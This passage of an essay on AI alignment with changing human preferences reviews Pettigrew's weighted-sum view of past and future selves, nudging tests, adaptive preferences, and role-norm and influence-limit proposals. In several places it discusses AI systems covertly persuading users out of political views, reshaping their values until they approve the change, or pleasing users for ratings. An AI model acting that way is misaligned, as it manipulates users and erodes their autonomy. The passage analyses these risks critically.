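| 80% | 20% | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 100% | 0% | 3 | 5 | Conservation |

The weights alone reverse the decision, since her values and the facts about the jobs are the same in every row. Pettigrew argues that rationality places few limits on the weights. For instance, people may give more weight to selves they feel close to or to selves who made sacrifices for them. An AI system that chose the weights would therefore be making the decision for her.

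The result of weighting each self equally depends on how we divide up a life, so equal weights are not neutral. If Aneri counts one past, one present and one future self, police work scores 5.3 and wins. Splitting her past into two periods with the same values lowers that score to 4.75, and police work loses.

The sum also works only if all the selves measure value on the same scale. Suppose Aneri would rate police work 10 as an officer, but that 10 is worth only 6 on her present scale. Police work then comes out ahead only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight. One proposed remedy sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects it because someone who imagined a new, worse outcome would then seem to value everything else more.

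Another objection is that describing a decision in more detail can change the result. In Pettigrew's example, a prospective parent decides whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Not adopting scores 1, while adopting scores 2 if the description leaves out Sophie's temperament and 0 if it includes it. But this reversal depends on an inconsistency in the 2018 manuscript's numbers, which give the parent a one-in-three chance of becoming certain of something false about Sophie. With probabilities that match the parent's evidence, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions. The problem could still arise if someone's future values depended on facts she hadn't learned. Pettigrew's answer is to include in the description everything that any of her selves will ever care about, but an assistant could hardly know all that in advance.

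### Which changes should count

A weighted sum treats a change in values the same way whether a book, a salesman or an illness caused it. Researchers who study nudges examine causes more closely. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, such as listing the healthy meals first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would be glad of it afterwards, having thought clearly and with all the relevant evidence. People who dislike being steered could still object, because the test can apply to being nudged as well as to the choice itself.

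In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what happens when a nudge changes people's values. The two people in the table are deciding whether to adopt a child.

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

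A government that nudged the first person into adopting would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test, even though she didn't want a child beforehand and approves only because the nudge worked. Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would prevent this. But the second person prefers parenthood at both times, and adopting would still lead her to a life she values at 12 when she could have had one she valued at 120.

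Pettigrew therefore asks for approval both before and after the nudge, but judges approval by weighted sums. With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, adoption scores 38 and the alternative 12 for the first person, while for the second person adoption scores 99 and the alternative 120. The revised test therefore allows the first nudge and forbids the second.

The first result is worrying if the test is applied to AI. The happy parent is so enthusiastic afterwards that any weight above about 3% on her future self is enough to override her present self's preferences. An AI system that changed people's values would pass in the same way if it made them enthusiastic enough about the new ones, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that wouldn't protect someone who simply didn't want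 to change.

Some philosophers say that people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. The happy parent could pass this test too. Pettigrew concludes that the problem is who does the nudging. In his view, governments, and perhaps others with great power over people's lives, should not shape aims that people haven't settled for themselves. The same concern plausibly applies to a company whose assistant advises hundreds of millions of people.

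Another possible test is whether the person consented in advance. In an example from Pettigrew's book, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he could come to do so by spending time with a more light-hearted friend. An assistant that helped him do this would be following his own wish. But people's wishes about what to value can change too, so we would still have to decide which of those wishes to follow.

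Here is how three of these tests would probably turn out in four typical cases:

| Change | Approval beforehand? | Approval afterwards? | Free of manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired user accepts any short answer | No | No, once rested | Yes |
| A worker stops wanting a promotion that her employer denies to women | No | Often | Often |
| A pupil comes to love a subject she had to study | Often not | Yes | Yes |
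| A chatbot covertly argues a user out of a political view | No | Often | No |

Fatigue is the easiest case. The assistant should give the tired user a short answer tonight but not record a preference for short answers in her lasting profile. On Stigler and Becker's approach, she wants help as much as ever, but reading takes more effort when she is tired.

The worker has what philosophers call an adaptive preference, formed by limiting her wants to what she can get. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk and obedience. If the worker had grown up expecting no promotion, she might approve both before and after. Someone who adjusts to a chronic illness by finding new things to care about would give much the same answers, yet few people would want an assistant to overrule the person who is ill.

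The pupil's answers are also much like the worker's. Requiring approval beforehand would rule out teaching reluctant pupils, while requiring it only afterwards would accept the worker's lowered expectations. The cases differ because the pupil gained knowledge and options, whereas the worker lost an option. If the employer began promoting women and she still wasn't interested, we would have more reason to accept her preference. An assistant could test her preference in a similar way by occasionally mentioning opportunities that her record gives it no reason to suggest.

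Learning can also fail the test of later approval. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would find the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. She will regret her choice either way, so asking how she will feel afterwards doesn't help her decide.

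If persuasion changed a person's values, their later approval of the change is weak evidence, because the persuasion may have produced the approval too. A better test is whether they would still approve after learning how they were persuaded. The AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories would probably pass, because they openly answered the evidence participants had given. Covert arguments against a basic income probably would not. Openness isn't enough if the claims are false, and people can't judge that from the conversation alone.

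All this, including telling the worker from the pupil, requires information that a list of choices doesn't contain, such as which options someone had, what she knew and who was trying to influence her.

### Two proposals that give up the fixed target

Tan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms of their social roles instead of with anyone's preferences. They argue that when a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean to match them. A system with a narrow job would follow standards specific to that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

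This helps when a user's approval is a poor guide. A good therapist doesn't encourage a client's drug use to get a better rating, and the same norm could apply to a chatbot even if its users would reward it for breaking the norm. When Alice orders a burger, a good assistant might also remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she has changed her mind, without first deciding whether the order or the request reflects her real values.

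But a good assistant still has to know what its user wants, so it must still estimate changing preferences within the limits set by its role. The role's norms can also change. Survey trends suggest that some shared standards would look outdated within a few years, and a standard negotiated under unequal conditions could preserve those conditions. People can at least debate and revise a written standard openly, whereas retraining a reward model on new ratings may change a system's standards without anyone deciding that it should. The proposal also depends on people reaching agreement, which will be hardest where their values differ most.

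Kanwal and Tran keep the aim of improving people's lives but limit how a system may change their preferences along the way. Besides their cap on influence, they propose four conditions:

| Condition | What it asks of the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values below a set level | People may need such conflict to reconsider their lives |
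| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's regret at the end below a set level | A system can reduce regret by changing the person who judges |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences | Someone has to decide what counts as an error |
| Empowerment | When unsure what someone wants, keep their options open | Too many options can also be a burden |

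The conditions partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A system that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist could satisfy reflective endorsement but would violate epistemic integrity. The worker who gave up on promotion is harder to protect. Losing her ambition could reduce her inner conflict and later regret, and she might have no false beliefs about her employer. Only the cap on influence and the condition about keeping options open would count against a system that encouraged her to give up. If she had already given up before she used the system, the cap could even count against helping her to want more.

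Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and accept that a system may have to intervene when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Deciding when that is the case requires a judgement about which preferences are harmful, and their conditions don't include one.

They don't think every system needs all of this. A system with small, temporary influence can use a simpler model of what people want, while one that is persistent, personalised or highly influential should meet stricter requirements.
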